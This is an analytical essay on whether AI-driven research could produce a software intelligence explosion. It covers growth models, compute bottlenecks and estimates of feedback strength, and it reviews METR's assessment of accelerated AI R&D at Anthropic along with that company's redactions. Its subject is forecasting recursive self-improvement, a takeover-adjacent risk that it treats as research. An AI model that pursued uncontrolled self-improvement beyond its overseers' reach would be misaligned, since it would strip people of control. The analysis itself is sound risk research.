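When research input grows steadily, software quality doubles r times for each doubling of the input.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of A also doubles R. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the growing difficulty. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year:

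| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

For any r above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Real progress would reach some limit first, so we can use the formula to predict whether progress speeds up but not how far it goes.

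Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this reasoning to Good's argument. Machines that can design better machines will not produce an intelligence explosion if improvements become harder to find too quickly. They note that steady progress has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Adding an input from outside

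So far the model has only one input, research labour. To add another, let L be research labour, human or AI, and let K be something the laboratory has to get from outside, such as experiments or computing time. A standard way to combine them, here with equal weights, is

R = [ ½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If both inputs start at 1 and K stays there, more labour has these effects on total research input:

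| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as for a research cycle that is half unavoidable waiting, so even unlimited labour can only double output. At an elasticity of 1, R is the square root of KL, so a hundredfold rise in labour raises output tenfold.

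Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling may be very high. With equal weights, it is 16 times the starting level at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. The ceiling also rises as the outside input's weight falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 2 times the starting level when that weight is 50% and 10 times when it is 10%.

Small increases in labour provide little evidence about where the ceiling on output is. Doubling labour raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and a laboratory could easily mistake one for the other. A hundredfold increase would double output in the first case and multiply it by 30 in the second.

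Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing:

- If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour must exceed 1. With equal weights, r has to be more than 2.
- If it is below 1, φ must exceed 1, so improvements would have to get easier as the software improved. A constant human workforce could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

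For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because about 70% of research and development spending goes to labour. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then multiply output by 25, and r would have to exceed only about 1.4. But some of that labour is physical work in laboratories, so 0.7 may be too high.

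Progress can still accelerate for a while when the elasticity is below 1. With r = 3, λ = 1 and equal weights, the speed of progress at an elasticity of 0.5 peaks when labour has doubled, at only 6% above its starting level. At an elasticity of 0.8, it peaks when labour has risen 16-fold, at about 25% above its starting level. Neither increase would look much like an explosion, even though r is high.

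The ceiling also rises if the outside input grows. In the long run, with an elasticity below 1, research input grows only as fast as its scarcest component. If computing for experiments triples every year and r is 1, software quality will triple every year too. Progress therefore continues, at a rate that depends on the growth of the outside input. Cunningham and colleagues add that better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This feedback could relieve the bottleneck, but factories and power stations take time to build, and progress that depends on more chips is no longer a software intelligence explosion.

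People can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Shrinking that share raises the limit that human labor sets on progress, so a bottleneck that looks severe at the start may matter less as AI learns the remaining tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it does not show whether those would prevent an intelligence explosion.

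### Constant and growing handicaps

We can use a simple series to test Forethought's claim that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration.

Let the first round of improvement take 12 months, and each later round 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is roughly what r = 2 gives in the first table. The rounds take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on. However many there are, the total stays below

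12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If a data shortage makes every round 50% longer, these times become 18, 12.6 and 8.8 months, and the limit becomes 60 months. Each round still takes 0.7 times as long as the last, so Forethought is right about a constant handicap.

A growing handicap can instead slow progress down. If it multiplies the first round by 1.5, the second by 1.5² and the third by 1.5³, the rounds take 18, 18.9 and 19.8 months. Each is 1.05 times as long as the last, because 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Rounds get shorter only if the handicap grows by less than 43% a round. If it grows by 20%, each round is 0.84 times as long as the last, and the total time approaches 90 months.

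A fixed wait in each round eventually stops progress from accelerating. If every round takes an extra month that nothing can shorten, ten rounds take about 49 months instead of 39. After that, each round takes slightly more than a month, so progress is still 12 times as fast as at the start.

Forethought's guess that data shortages would at most double the length of an explosion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. That is plausible for the effort of producing worked examples of each new technique, but less so for building tests, if each generation of models needs much harder ones and AI does not get better at making them equally fast. One would have to measure the handicap over several generations to know whether it is growing.

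### Can researchers replace computing?

For AI research, the outside input that economists have studied most is computing for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated its elasticity of substitution with labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over those years compared with researchers' pay, and the estimate relies on how the companies responded:

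ln(computing per employee) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing and companies respond by using about 10% more computing per employee, the elasticity is about 1. A stronger response implies a higher elasticity.

This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers can replace computing fairly easily. If labour and computing have equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour would give about 35 times the output.

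Whitfill and Wu also repeated their estimate using the number of experiments instead of the amount of compute. Experiments close to the size of the largest models become more expensive as those models grow, even though chips get cheaper. The same 27 observations then gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

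One estimate suggests that a software intelligence explosion is possible, the other nearly rules it out, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs, which would make experiments far more important than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

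Good researchers can also learn more from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-sized training run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 experiments with the compute that one full-sized run would use. If this ability stays constant, it does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI systems became steadily better at such predictions, the same hardware could run a growing number of useful experiments. Past data on human researchers cannot show how far this improvement could go.

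### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI does only part of the research today, so doubling the quality of the software does not double the research input. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the feedback into three factors:

x = r × (rise in research input per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of software quality)

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if x, the strength of the whole loop, exceeds 1.

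Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to that score. For x to reach 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers report about working with AI. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half, so x is about 0.6.

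They describe the calculation as very rough, and changing one input reverses its conclusion. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite one of tenfold growth. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the loop would already sustain itself. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than they assume, which would reduce r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

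The productivity reports are uncertain too. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, people typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Anthropic reported that its own staff were roughly four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

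Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by measuring how much code Anthropic's staff produce. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a weight of one third on coding, eight times as much code doubles output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, which would make the real gain smaller.

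Even if x exceeded 1, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process uses almost no compute, the total has halved, and improving the process further has almost no effect. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also point out that some improvements have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

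The acceleration might also affect only skills whose results a computer can check, such as writing fast code, while other skills improve slowly for lack of data. Software progress would then speed up without much effect on the wider economy, at least until the new methods helped with other kinds of work.

### Delays and rival laboratories

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar threshold in a different way. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio exceeds 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Hiring more staff or buying more computers makes research faster, but in the simplest version of the model it does not change the ratio. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration.

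The time it takes to develop a successor limits the speed of capability gains, but it doesn't affect the threshold either. If the number is 2 and a successor takes six months, a small improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much research the laboratory does in between. The fixed month in the earlier series has a similar effect.

The paper illustrates this with simulations in which progress has a fixed limit. It places human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80% of the way. Without feedback, reaching them takes 24 and 96 years. Feedback too weak ever to cross the threshold shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback shortens both to less than five years. In every case, increasing difficulty eventually brings the number below 1. The paper chose the strength of the feedback for illustration and took the 24 years from surveys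 of experts, so these times are not forecasts.

Laboratories that learn from each other can sustain an acceleration together even if none could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a feedback number of 0.7 on their own, which is too low to sustain an acceleration. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, together they have 1.1, which is enough. A rival's published discovery comes from outside the company but is part of the industry's feedback loop, so an estimate based on one company may understate the industry's feedback.

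### Two sceptical accounts

In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If we read this as a loop strength, x is between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with about 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues. Naam still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

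Naam supports his view with OpenAI's data on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of about three hours. Naam infers that AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

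This is good evidence that AI could not run a research programme alone in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because a model that needs frequent help can still save a researcher a lot of time. Naam also acknowledges that the sets of tasks differ in more than difficulty. Noah Smith, who runs the blog, calls himself agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions.

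In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He accepts that AI models will become central to AI development but thinks friction will cancel much of the gain. He expects more of the work to be repetitive or wasted as a laboratory adds agents and computing, which corresponds to a low λ in the growth model.

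Lambert's main example is that AI is good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. This may well be true of present systems, but even severe friction doesn't imply linear progress. If half of every gain is lost, a loop with a strength of 3 still has a strength of 1.5, so the argument needs an estimate of how large the losses are and whether they grow.

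### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

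The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two possible reasons for this lower estimate. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

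METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers rather than making important contributions on its own, but METR saw signs that this could soon change.

Employees' estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people gave them with little thought in informal polls and because a faster employee does not make the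 whole company equally faster. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, 12 times the labour gives only 1.8 times the output.

METR also looked for outside limits and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months. This counts against the view that such limits are already slowing Anthropic severely. But METR has little confidence in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding is also little evidence for or against a later ceiling, since different elasticities produce similar results until research labour has increased greatly.

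Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

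*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises how Anthropic described its progress in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the main indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but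 thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The growth model gives some reason for caution. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, if staff and computing grow steadily, feedback with a strength of x below 1 eventually multiplies the growth of capability by

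1 / (1 − x)

A doubling therefore requires an x of only 0.5, well short of a self-sustaining loop. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an x of about 0.2 to 0.7. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the central value of x is about 0.4. Naam's estimate would give a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25, which is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate but compatible with the lowest figures from METR's other analyses.

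A doubling could also be a warning, because under the same formula, raising x from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the speed-up from twofold to fivefold, and at 0.9 it is tenfold. The formula applies only after the feedback has had time to take full effect, so the current feedback loop may be stronger than the measured speed-up implies. Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect of AI on research productivity has been increasing.

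However, the doubling might partly reflect what the index measures. Training compute did not start growing faster, so better algorithms and data would have to explain the whole increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, alongside their threefold figure for software efficiency. With those figures, capability would grow twice as fast only if software efficiency improved about 40-fold a year instead of threefold. That may have happened, but the index could also have risen because Anthropic trained its models on tasks like those in the tests. METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in other work. It also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.
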